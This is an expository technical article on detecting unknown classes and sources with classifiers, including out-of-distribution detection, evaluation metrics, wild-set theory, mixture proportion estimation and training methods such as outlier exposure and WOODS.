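# Detecting unknown classes and sources with unlabelled auxiliary data

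## What does it mean to detect an unknown class or source?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes learned from labelled examples. Detecting an unknown class means determining that an input belongs to none of them, so that the system can reject it or hand it to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters an object absent from its training data. Some researchers add training data beyond the labelled examples. The easiest to collect are the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier already receives, which include both known and unknown classes.

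CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The network assigned it to one of them with a confidence of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for an image from CIFAR-10.

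The same thing happens with sources. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) trained a classifier to tell images made by OpenAI's DALL·E 3 from those made by three other generators. Companies keep releasing new generators, and the classifier has no examples from them. In the older version of this task, which *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) calls closed-set attribution, the training data covers every generator.

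The trouble starts in the last step of an ordinary classifier. For an input x the network computes one number per class, called a logit and written f_y(x) for class y. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

The softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give the example of a photograph of rocks that a network labels "baseball". An unknown input often gets a high probability for one class because the exponential magnifies small gaps between logits: with ten classes, one logit of 5 and nine of 0 give the top class 94%. Adding an "other" class helps with the kinds of input collected for it, but as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can collect examples of everything.

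In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Their starting point was geometric. A linear support vector machine, a common classifier at the time, divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, and everything on one side gets the label "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. In their illustration a raccoon ends up there. They therefore defined an *open space risk*: of all the space that the classifier labels "dog", the fraction that lies far from the training samples. Open-set recognition then means minimising this risk together with the ordinary error on the training data. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

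openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

If a classifier is trained on ten classes, must recognise those ten, and is tested on twenty, the openness of the problem is 1 − √(20/30), or about 18%.

### Four names for overlapping tasks

Yang and colleagues sort the related tasks by four criteria: what kind of change counts as unknown, whether the known data holds one class or several, whether the system must also tell the known classes apart, and whether it is trained before new inputs arrive or receives all the data at once. The change can be a *semantic shift*, which introduces a new class, or a *covariate shift*, which alters how the inputs look but keeps the same classes, as when sketches of dogs replace photographs of dogs. The table below compares four of the tasks by the kind of change and whether the system must tell known classes apart.

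| Task | What counts as unknown | Must it also sort known samples into classes? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a defined normal, in class or in appearance | No |
| Novelty detection | A new class | No |
| Open-set recognition | A new class | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Usually a new class | Yes |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are, for most purposes, the same task. According to *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark, they differ only in how researchers test them. In open-set recognition, researchers usually train on some of a dataset's classes and hold back the rest as unknowns, while in OOD detection they train on a whole dataset and use other datasets as the unknowns. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from both traditions on both kinds of test and found that methods that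 did well on one tended to do well on the other. Novelty detection does not sort known samples into classes. With a single known class there is nothing to sort, which is why *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats novelty detection as an extreme case of open-set recognition.

Yang and colleagues note that researchers in open-set recognition discourage extra training data, because their theory requires a guaranteed bound on the risk in open space. Methods that learn from extra outliers have therefore mostly developed under the name of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Papers on OOD detection call data from known classes "in-distribution" (ID) and data from unknown classes "out-of-distribution".

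Image generators fit this scheme a little awkwardly, because what counts as unknown depends on the labels. An object classifier should still label a cat drawn by a new generator as a cat, but for a classifier of generators the same picture belongs to a new class. A method that detects new kinds of object may therefore miss a new generator whose pictures show familiar things. There are also two ways to set up the task. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) describes the open-set version, in which the classifier names the generator if it is a known one and otherwise answers "unknown". Thieu and colleagues ask only whether an image comes from one target generator, so images from all other generators, known or unknown, and real photographs are labelled "not the target".

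### Scores that need no extra data

A detector gives each input a score and accepts the input as known if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the top class got an average probability of 91%. This probability is useless as a measure of confidence, but real digits scored higher still, so it separated digits from noise fairly well.

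Liu and colleagues proposed the *energy* instead:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

T is a constant, usually 1. Known inputs tend to have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. If one of ten logits is 5 and the other nine are 0, adding 5 to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy from −5.06 to −10.06. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, which carries information about whether an input resembles the training data. The house number and the CIFAR-10 image had similar confidences, 0.99 and 1.0, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19.

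A third family of methods uses the features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. These methods classify an input as unknown if its features are far from those of every known class. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the known samples vary in each direction. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists a simpler alternative, the distance to the k-th nearest training sample.

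All three can fail, for related reasons. An unknown input may not look uncertain; as *Learning and the Unknown* puts it, "uncertain is not unknown". Its features may not be unusual either, because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues, training a network only to separate its known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from anything else.

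### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test contains 20 known images and 5 unknown ones, and a higher score means an image is more likely to be known. Of the known images, 18 score above 0.8 and the other two score 0.5 and 0.3. The unknown images score 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

**FPR95** is the percentage of unknown images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones, so lower is better. Here 95% means 19 of the 20 known images, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Two of the five unknown images pass it, so FPR95 is 40%. Setting the threshold requires only known samples, which a developer already has.

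**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, and the known image scores higher in 95 of them, so AUROC is 0.95. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Despite this high AUROC, the detector accepts two of the five unknown images as known at a threshold that developers commonly use.

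To compute **average precision**, we rank all images from the highest score down. At each known image, we take the share of known images among those ranked so far, and then we average these shares. In the example, this gives 0.99. If we rank from the lowest score up and treat the unknown images as the ones to find, the same scores give 0.83. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which group counts as positive and on how common that group is. If the test had ten copies of each unknown image, FPR95 and AUROC would not change, but average precision for the known images would drop to 0.94, and the detector would accept 20 unknown images alongside 19 known ones. Thieu and colleagues use 600 test images from each source and compare the target with one other source at a time, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

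The "FPR" in FPR95 stands for false positive rate. In this literature "positive" usually means *known*, so a false positive is an unknown input that the detector has accepted. This is easy to misread because in a medical test, a false positive is a false alarm. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the "known" convention. For a DALL·E 3 detector, a false positive is an image from another source that the detector attributes to DALL·E 3. Thieu and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that its classifier did this to roughly 5–10% of images from other AI models. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, instead treats unknown samples as positive.

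By these measures, the scores that need no extra data leave much room for improvement. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Liu and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 51% for the softmax score and 33% for the energy score. CIFAR-100 is harder, with a hundred classes. For it, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, measured averages of 80% for softmax, 72% for energy and 60% for the Mahalanobis distance. Results also vary widely between test sets, and the better score on one can be the worse on another, so someone who doesn't know what the unknowns will look like has little basis for choosing a score. For example, two of the test sets come from the same collection of scene photographs, one with the pictures shrunk and the other with them cropped. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 21% of the shrunken pictures and 91% of the cropped ones,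 while the energy detector accepted 79% and 35%.

### Three kinds of training data

Extra data can provide some of the information that the known classes lack. Methods in this field use up to three kinds of training data.

*Labelled known samples* are the ordinary training set. An *auxiliary outlier set* is a separate collection that should contain no samples of the known classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced outlier exposure, a method that trains on such a set. Liu and colleagues, for instance, took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Katz-Samuels and colleagues object that this cleaning takes a lot of work, and that a set collected in advance may not resemble the data the classifier later receives.

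Their alternative is a *wild set*: unlabelled inputs from the place where the classifier is in use. They describe it as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

P_in is the distribution of known samples, P_out is the distribution of unknown samples, and the mixing ratio π is the share of unknown samples in the wild set. If π is 0.1, a wild set of 10,000 images contains about 1,000 unknown ones. As Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) stress in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, the learning method receives only the mixture. It has no labels showing which images are unknown, and treating the whole set as unknown would mislabel the other 9,000 or so.

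When the task is to recognise one target, the known part of the mixture contains both samples of the target and samples of non-target sources. Thieu and colleagues built a wild set from 14 sources with 67 images each. Ten of the sources had no labelled samples, so π is about 0.71. One of the other four was DALL·E 3, the generator that the classifier had to recognise, so about 7% of the wild images came from the target.

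A wild set also divides unknowns into two kinds. An *observed unknown* is a class or source with unlabelled samples in the wild set. An *unseen unknown* appears in neither the wild set nor the labelled data. In the test by Thieu and colleagues, the generator Midjourney is an observed unknown and Stable Diffusion 2 is an unseen one. Katz-Samuels and colleagues test both situations, which they call "stationary" and "non-stationary". In the stationary test, they mix images of house numbers into the wild set and check whether the detector rejects other images of house numbers. In the non-stationary test, they mix in random images from the web instead and still check whether the detector rejects house numbers.

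A low FPR95 on observed unknowns is no evidence about performance on unseen ones. A detector can do well on observed unknowns by learning what those classes look like, but to reject unseen ones, what it learns must also apply to classes it wasn't trained on. A newly released image generator is an unseen unknown until its images appear in the wild set, and the detector benefits from those images only after it is retrained.

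## Why can an unlabelled mixture reveal a class that nobody has labelled?

A developer who collects an unlabelled wild set also has labelled samples of the known classes, which show what the known part of the mixture should look like. If some kind of sample is more common in the wild set than among the labelled samples, the excess must come from unknown classes. Suppose 5% of the labelled known images are dark, but 12.5% of the wild images are. Most of the dark wild images must then be unknown, even though nobody can tell which ones, and a detector that rejects dark images will catch them.

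Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, turned this idea into a theory. Their name for the task means learning to detect unknowns from a sample of known data plus an unlabelled mixture. Two error rates matter. The false-alarm rate α is the share of known samples that the detector rejects, and the miss rate β is the share of unknown samples that it accepts. FPR95 is therefore the miss rate when α is 5%. (Blanchard and colleagues call α the "false positive rate", the opposite of the convention behind FPR95.)

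By the mixture formula, the detector accepts this share of the wild set:

accepted share = (1 − π)(1 − α) + πβ

The developer can measure α on labelled known samples and can count how many samples in the wild set the detector accepts. The developer may not know the mixing ratio π, but it is the same for every detector. So if two detectors have the same α, the first term is the same for both, and the one that accepts less of the wild set must accept fewer unknowns.

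For example, let π be 0.1 and α be 5%. A detector that misses 20% of the unknowns accepts 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5% of the wild set. A detector with no misses accepts 85.5%, and one that misses every unknown accepts 95.5%.

This suggests that a developer can train a detector simply by holding α at 5% and rejecting as much of the wild set as possible. In effect, the developer trains an ordinary classifier with the labelled known samples as one class and the whole wild set as the other. Nine in ten of the wild samples then have the wrong label, but this doesn't change which detector is best, because with α fixed every detector accepts the same share of those samples.

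### The Neyman-Pearson test

*Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2024) defines Neyman-Pearson classification as minimising the error on one class while keeping the error on the other below a set limit. Here, that means finding the detector with the fewest misses among those whose false-alarm rate is at most α. If we knew how common each input x is among known samples, p_in(x), and among unknown ones, p_out(x), the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give us the best detector. It rejects x when p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds a threshold, which we set so that the false-alarm rate is α.

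The developer has no samples from p_out alone. But dividing the mixture formula by p_in(x) gives

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

As long as π is above zero, the left side rises whenever p_out(x)/p_in(x) rises. The two ratios therefore rank all inputs in the same order and give the same test at the same false-alarm rate, so the developer does not need to know π.

To see this with numbers, sort images by brightness into three ranges of equal width, again with π = 0.1:

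| | Dark | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known images | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| Share of unknown images | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of wild images | 12.5% | 82.9% | 4.6% |
| Unknown share ÷ known share | 16 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| Wild share ÷ known share | 2.5 | 0.91 | 1.15 |

The developer cannot fill in the rows that involve unknown images. The last row needs only known and wild images, and it puts the three ranges in the same order: dark, bright, medium. If the detector may reject 5% of known images, it should reject the dark ones. It then misses 20% of the unknowns and accepts 87.5% of the wild set, as in the calculation above.

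A real detector cannot implement every possible rule, so Blanchard and colleagues also proved the equivalence for a restricted family of detectors, if the family can reach the allowed false-alarm rate exactly. The argument covers only the unknowns in the wild set, since a class absent from that set adds nothing to p_wild. If π is zero, the ratio p_wild/p_in equals 1 everywhere, and the classifier can do no better than guess.

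### The 1/π penalty

In the example, the gap between a perfect detector and a useless one is only ten points of accepted share. Small errors in measuring that share therefore matter a great deal. Solving the first formula for the miss rate gives

β = [accepted share − (1 − π)(1 − α)] / π

Suppose the wild set has 1,000 samples and the detector accepts 875 of them. The standard error of the accepted share is √(0.875 × 0.125 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. Dividing by π = 0.1 gives a standard error of about ten points for the miss rate. The estimated miss rate is 20%, but anything from 0% to 40% is plausible, even if the developer knows π and α exactly. If someone labelled the hundred or so unknown images in the set, the standard error would be only four points.

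Quadrupling the sample size only halves the sampling error. To estimate the miss rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the developer would need about 110,000 wild samples at π = 0.1 and more than five million at π = 0.01.

An error in α does similar damage. If the detector really rejects 6% of known samples and the developer believes it rejects 5%, the estimated miss rate comes out nine points too low. Blanchard and colleagues' main theorem covers both kinds of error. If a detector's false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, then

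excess miss rate ≤ (1/π) · [excess accepted share + (1 − π)ε]

where "excess" means the amount above the best detector in the family with a false-alarm rate of at most α. For a detector that the developer chooses by counting errors on m labelled known samples and n wild ones, they derive a bound of the form

excess miss rate ≤ (c/π) · (ε_m + ε_n), with ε_k = √((V log k − log δ)/k)

Here c is a constant, δ sets how often the bound may fail, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of detectors is. V is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. Kalan and Kpotufe proved that in Neyman-Pearson classification the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, unless the family of detectors is very simple, so a better algorithm would not remove the square root.

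The factor 1/π also appears in the bound for WOODS, the method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues built on this theory for neural networks.

### What a detector must assume without a wild set

When only known data is available, the traditional approach is to estimate p_in(x) and reject inputs where it is low. Statisticians call the region where it is high a density level set. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this approach implicitly assumes unknowns are equally common everywhere. Rejecting inputs with low p_in(x) is the same as rejecting inputs with high 1/p_in(x), which is the Neyman-Pearson test for unknowns distributed that way.

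In the brightness example, a level-set detector rejects bright images first, because they are the rarest among the known images. If it rejects only those, it misses 90% of the unknowns. Dark images are a little more common among the known images, and nothing in the known data suggests that unknowns will be concentrated there.

Blanchard and colleagues compared the two approaches on 18 standard datasets. They treated one class in each dataset as known and the other as unknown, and estimated the densities by smoothing the samples. The table gives the AUROC on five of the datasets.

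| Dataset | Features | Known data only | Wild set, π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 5 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.590 |
| Heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.520 |
| Splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

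On Ionosphere and Splice, the level-set detector did worse than random guessing because the unknowns tended to lie where known samples were dense. Adding the wild set fixed this, and it generally helped most on datasets with many features, where the assumption that unknowns are evenly spread is least realistic.

But the wild-set method does worse when π is small. Over the 18 datasets, its average rank was better than the level-set detector's at π = 0.5 but worse at π = 0.1. These wild sets were small, and at π = 0.1 some contained fewer than ten unknowns, so the results are weak evidence about a deployed system that collects millions of inputs.

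As a compromise, Blanchard and colleagues also tried adding artificial points, spread evenly over the input space, to the wild set. These points dominate when the wild set contains few real unknowns, making the detector behave like a level-set detector, but have little influence when it contains many. With half as many artificial points as wild samples, the AUROC at π = 0.1 rose from 0.593 to 0.776 on Heart but fell from 0.630 to 0.584 on Splice. This version had the best average rank across all the datasets at π = 0.1.

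Evenly spread points represent unknown images poorly, since almost all of them would look like noise. Kliger and Fleishman (2018), in *Novelty Detection with GAN*, instead trained a neural network to generate artificial samples close to the known data. They concede that nobody can design a generator that produces the real unknowns without samples or some specific knowledge of them.

### Estimating the mixing ratio

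You can choose the best detector without knowing π, but you need π to calculate its miss rate. If a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts 87.5% of the wild set, its miss rate is 57.5% if π is 0.2, 20% if π is 0.1, and almost zero if π is 0.079.

*Mixture proportion estimation* is the task of finding π from a known sample and a wild set. In general it has no unique answer, even with unlimited data. The wild images in the brightness example could be 10% unknown, as I assumed when building the table.

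They could also be 20% unknown if half of the unknown images were indistinguishable from known ones, or even 100% unknown if the unknown distribution matched the whole mixture.

What the data does determine is the smallest possible π:

π_min = 1 − min over x of p_wild(x)/p_in(x)

In the example, the smallest ratio is 0.911, for medium images, so π_min is 8.9%, whereas the true value is 10%. π_min is 1.1 points too low because about 11% of the unknown distribution has exactly the same mix of dark, medium and bright images as the known distribution.

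π_min equals π if P_out contains no such hidden portion of P_in. Formally, there must be no way to write P_out as γP_in + (1 − γ)Q with γ above zero, where Q is any other distribution. Researchers call this condition *irreducibility*. It holds, for instance, if some kinds of known image never occur among the unknowns. If no unknown image had medium brightness, the smallest ratio would be exactly 0.9.

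Even without this condition, any detector gives a lower bound on π:

π ≥ 1 − (accepted share of wild samples / accepted share of known samples)

For the detector that rejects dark images, the lower bound on π is 1 − 0.875/0.95, or 7.9%. If the bound stays above zero after an allowance for sampling error, the developer can conclude that the wild set contains unknowns. As Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024) note in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, this amounts to a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The developer cannot conclude that the wild set contains no unknowns, however. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no useful upper bound on π holds for all distributions, because unknowns can be arbitrarily hard to tell from known samples.

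*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical method that starts with a classifier trained to separate known samples from wild ones. The method takes the held-out samples that the classifier scores as most likely to be known. If this group contains 30% of the known samples and 27% of the wild ones, the estimate of 1 − π is 27/30, or 0.9. If the group contains no unknowns, the only error is sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. A smaller group is usually purer but gives a noisier ratio, so the method picks the cutoff that minimises an upper confidence bound on the ratio.

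Irreducibility fails in some real applications. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a radiation detector used to find caesium-137. The known distribution is the laboratory spectrum of caesium, and the unknown one is background radiation, which varies from place to place. Background radiation covers all the energies that caesium emits, so standard methods overestimate the share of caesium.

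Their remedy requires outside knowledge about part of the data. In the brightness example, an expert might check a random sample of the medium wild images and find that 98.8% are known. Multiplying the ratio 0.911 by 0.988 gives 0.9, the correct value of 1 − π.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

The same problem has been studied for longer as positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, in which a classifier must separate positive from negative examples using training data that has labels for only some of the positives. The known samples correspond to the positives, and the wild set corresponds to the unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient whose record shows no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes.

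Most PU methods assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. If so, the probability that an example has a label is proportional to the probability that it is positive. A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples therefore ranks examples correctly by their probability of being positive, which is the Neyman-Pearson argument restated.

With an estimate of π, PU methods can go beyond ranking. They can calculate the average loss on unknowns, which nobody can measure directly, from two averages that a developer can measure:

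loss on unknowns = [loss on wild samples − (1 − π) · loss on known samples] / π

Here each loss is the penalty for failing to label a sample as unknown. Risk estimators for open-set classifiers extend this subtraction to several known classes.

The assumption about random sampling often fails. Bekker and Davis note that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their income and how severe their symptoms are, so diagnosed patients are not typical of all patients. A wild set has the same problem. Suppose 5% of the labelled known images are dark, but the deployed camera also works at night, and 10% of the known images it takes are dark. Even if the wild set contained no unknowns, dark images would be twice as common in it as in the labelled data. The detector would learn to reject dark images, and all of its rejections would be false alarms.

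False alarms can be a problem even when the assumption holds. Out of 1,000 wild images in the original example, the detector rejects 80 unknown ones and 45 known ones, so 36% of its rejections are wrong. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, control this percentage, on average, instead of α. Their method, AdaDetect, sets aside some of the labelled known samples, mixes them into the wild set, and trains a classifier to separate the remaining known samples from the mixture. A wild sample counts as unknown if it scores higher than nearly all the set-aside samples. The exact cutoff depends on the percentage of wrong rejections the user will tolerate.

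Marandon and colleagues used AdaDetect to find handwritten 9s in a mixture of 4s and 9s, with only 4s as labelled data. AdaDetect's guarantee on false alarms holds for any classifier, but a poor one will find few unknowns. The guarantee requires the known samples in the wild set to be statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones, so it would not hold in the night-time camera example.

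## How is a detector trained on outliers, and what if they are not clean?

Blanchard and colleagues built their detectors by estimating how common each kind of input is. That is impractical for photographs, since even a tiny CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. For images, researchers instead retrain the classifier to respond differently to known images and to a set of outliers. Three common ways of doing this need a clean outlier set, one with no images of the known classes. A wild set includes some of those images, so training on it in these ways makes the network less confident about classes it should recognise. A fourth method, WOODS, can train on a wild set and limits how many known images the detector may reject.

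### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It takes a trained classifier and continues its training on known images and outliers together. The network must still give each known image the right label, but it should give an outlier the same probability for every class. The loss is

L = average over known images of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x)]

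Here K is the number of known classes and λ is the weight on the outliers. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction, and it is lowest when the network gives every class probability 1/K.

With ten classes, a uniform prediction gives the second term its minimum of 2.30. If the network instead gives one class 94% and splits the rest evenly, the term is 4.52. Training then lowers the logit of the 94% class and raises the other nine. The largest softmax probability becomes low for outliers, and ideally for other unknown images, which makes it a better detection score.

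Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and trained for ten extra epochs, or passes through the data. They tested on kinds of unknowns that were not in the outlier set. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100.

The choice of outliers matters. When the outliers were images distorted with noise, the network quickly learned to spot the noise and got no better at detecting other unknowns. Variety helped more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved when the outliers came from 30 classes of CIFAR-100 instead of 10, but adding more classes after that made little difference. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* that outliers close to the known classes are especially hard to collect. Their method alters the available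 outliers during training to create ones that are harder to tell apart from the known classes.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at classifying the known classes. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without it, and found that it reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of the known classes that looked different from the training images. They attribute the drop to the training objective, which trains the network to make uncertain predictions on a large and varied set of images.

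### Energy-based training

Outlier exposure makes the logits of an outlier equal but does not determine how large they are. Ten logits of 0 and ten logits of 5 both give a uniform prediction, although the energies are −2.30 and −7.30. Liu and colleagues therefore train the energy directly. To the usual cross-entropy loss they add, with a weight of 0.1,

L_energy = average over known images of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)]² + average over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x))]²

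The two margins m_in and m_out are constants. A known image adds to the loss if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier does so if its energy is below m_out. Suppose m_in is −23 and m_out is −5. The CIFAR-10 image with an energy of −11.19 then has a penalty of 11.81², or about 139. If the house number with an energy of −7.11 were an outlier in the training set, its penalty would be 2.11², or about 4.5. Training pushes the first energy down and the second up. (The paper lists the candidate values for the margins the wrong way round. The loss creates a gap only if m_in is the lower one.)

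Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the difference between the two energies. They preferred two separate margins because, with a single margin, the difference stabilised during training but the energies themselves kept drifting. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, energy-based training had an average FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure using the same outliers. Without training on outliers, the energy score had an FPR95 of 33%.

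### An extra class for unknowns

Another option is to give the classifier K + 1 outputs, label every outlier as class K + 1, and use the probability of that class as the score. A time-series benchmark, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still groups its outliers this way, in a single pool called C+1.

The three methods are more alike than they look. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what each would learn with unlimited data and a perfect network. Let r(x) be the probability that an input comes from the known data and not from the outlier set. Let c(x) be the probability of its most likely class, assuming that it is known. The ideal scores are:

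| Method | Score | What the score equals in the ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based training | Negative energy | r(x), rescaled |
| Extra class | 1 − probability of the extra class | r(x) |
| Extra class | Highest probability among the known classes | r(x) · c(x) |
| Outlier exposure | Highest probability | 1/K + r(x) · (c(x) − 1/K) |

If the test unknowns come from the same distribution as the outliers, r(x) alone gives the best ranking, because it orders inputs by p_out(x)/p_in(x), as the Neyman-Pearson test does. Outlier exposure mixes in the classifier's confidence, which can change the order. With ten classes, a blurry known image that could be a cat or a dog, with r = 0.95 and c = 0.5, scores 0.48. An image that looks exactly like a truck, with r = 0.5 and c = 1, scores 0.55, even though it is much more likely to be an outlier.

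The mixing can also help when the test unknowns differ from the training outliers, because r(x) may then be unreliable, and the classifier's confidence depends less on which outliers the developer chose. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

### When the outlier set contains known classes

All three methods treat every image in the outlier set as unknown, so they assume it contains no samples of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, removed web images that appear in CIFAR. This removes duplicates, but the collection may well contain other photographs of known classes such as cats and trucks.

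A wild set breaks the assumption on a much larger scale. Suppose one is used for outlier exposure, with π = 0.1 and CIFAR-100 as the known data. If a training step uses 128 labelled images and 128 wild ones, about 115 of the wild images belong to known classes. The network then learns to answer "fox" for a labelled photograph of a fox, but to give each of the hundred classes a probability of 1% for an unlabelled one. This is wild-set label noise, where the method treats all wild samples as unknown although most are not.

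In the ideal case, the noise doesn't change the ranking by r(x). With a wild set in place of the outliers and equal weight on both sets, we get

r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_wild(x))

This still falls as p_out(x)/p_in(x) rises, so the order of the inputs is the same as with clean outliers. But the gap between known and unknown inputs shrinks. For an image of a kind that never occurs among the unknowns, r(x) is 1 with clean outliers. Here p_wild is 0.9 times p_in for that image, so r(x) is only 1/1.9, or 0.53. In energy-based training with margins of −23 and −5, its ideal energy rises from −23 to about −14.5, while an image unlike any known one stays at −5. The gap shrinks from 18 to 9.5, which makes a real network trained on limited data more likely to get the order wrong.

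The noise also makes the network less confident when it classifies known images. With λ = 0.5, the ideal network for outlier exposure would give even an unmistakable fox only about a 69% probability of being a fox. A smaller λ would reduce this effect but also weaken the signal from the unknown images.

### WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed WOODS, short for "Wild OOD detection sans Supervision", for data of this kind. More recent methods, such as *Medix* (2025), still use the same mixture model of the wild set. The developer would ideally solve this problem:

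- minimise the share of unknown samples that the detector accepts,
- while rejecting at most a share α of known samples,
- and keeping the classification error on known samples at or below a limit τ.

Nobody has a dataset of only unknowns, so WOODS minimises the share of *wild* samples that the detector accepts, as in the theory of Blanchard and colleagues.

Without the limit α, the detector could minimise the share of wild samples it accepts by rejecting everything. The limit prevents this by allowing it to reject at most 5% of the labelled known images. The known images in the wild set come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a detector that accepts 95% of one group will accept about 95% of the other. It can then lower the share of wild samples it accepts only by rejecting more of the unknowns.

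The limit τ is needed because the detector and the classifier share a network. WOODS computes its score, the energy, from the same logits that determine the class. Without τ, changing the logits to separate known from unknown images could ruin the classification.

### A loss the network can learn from

WOODS accepts an input if its energy is below 0 and rejects it otherwise. The energy is positive only if all the logits are sufficiently negative. For example, with ten equal logits, each must be below −2.3.

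A network cannot learn directly from a count of accepted images, because a small change to its weights usually leaves the count the same. WOODS therefore replaces the yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(a · E(x)))

s(x) is close to 1 for an input with very low energy, 0.5 at an energy of 0, and close to 0 at very high energy. The network learns the slope a along with its other weights. (In the paper the slope is w = −a, so w must be negative for known images to have negative energy.) If a were fixed at 1, the house number with an energy of −7.11 would have s(x) = 0.999, where the curve is almost flat and training has little effect. At a = 0.1, its s(x) is 0.67, and raising its energy lowers the loss noticeably.

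The problem then becomes:

- minimise the average of s(x) over the wild images,
- with the average of 1 − s(x) over the labelled known images at most α,
- and the average cross-entropy over the labelled known images at most τ.

In the experiments, α is 0.05 and τ is twice the loss of the original classifier. The smooth limit is looser than the original one. Every known image that the detector rejects has a 1 − s(x) of at least 0.5, so an average of 0.05 allows the detector to reject up to 10% of known images. This doesn't distort FPR95, which uses a new threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

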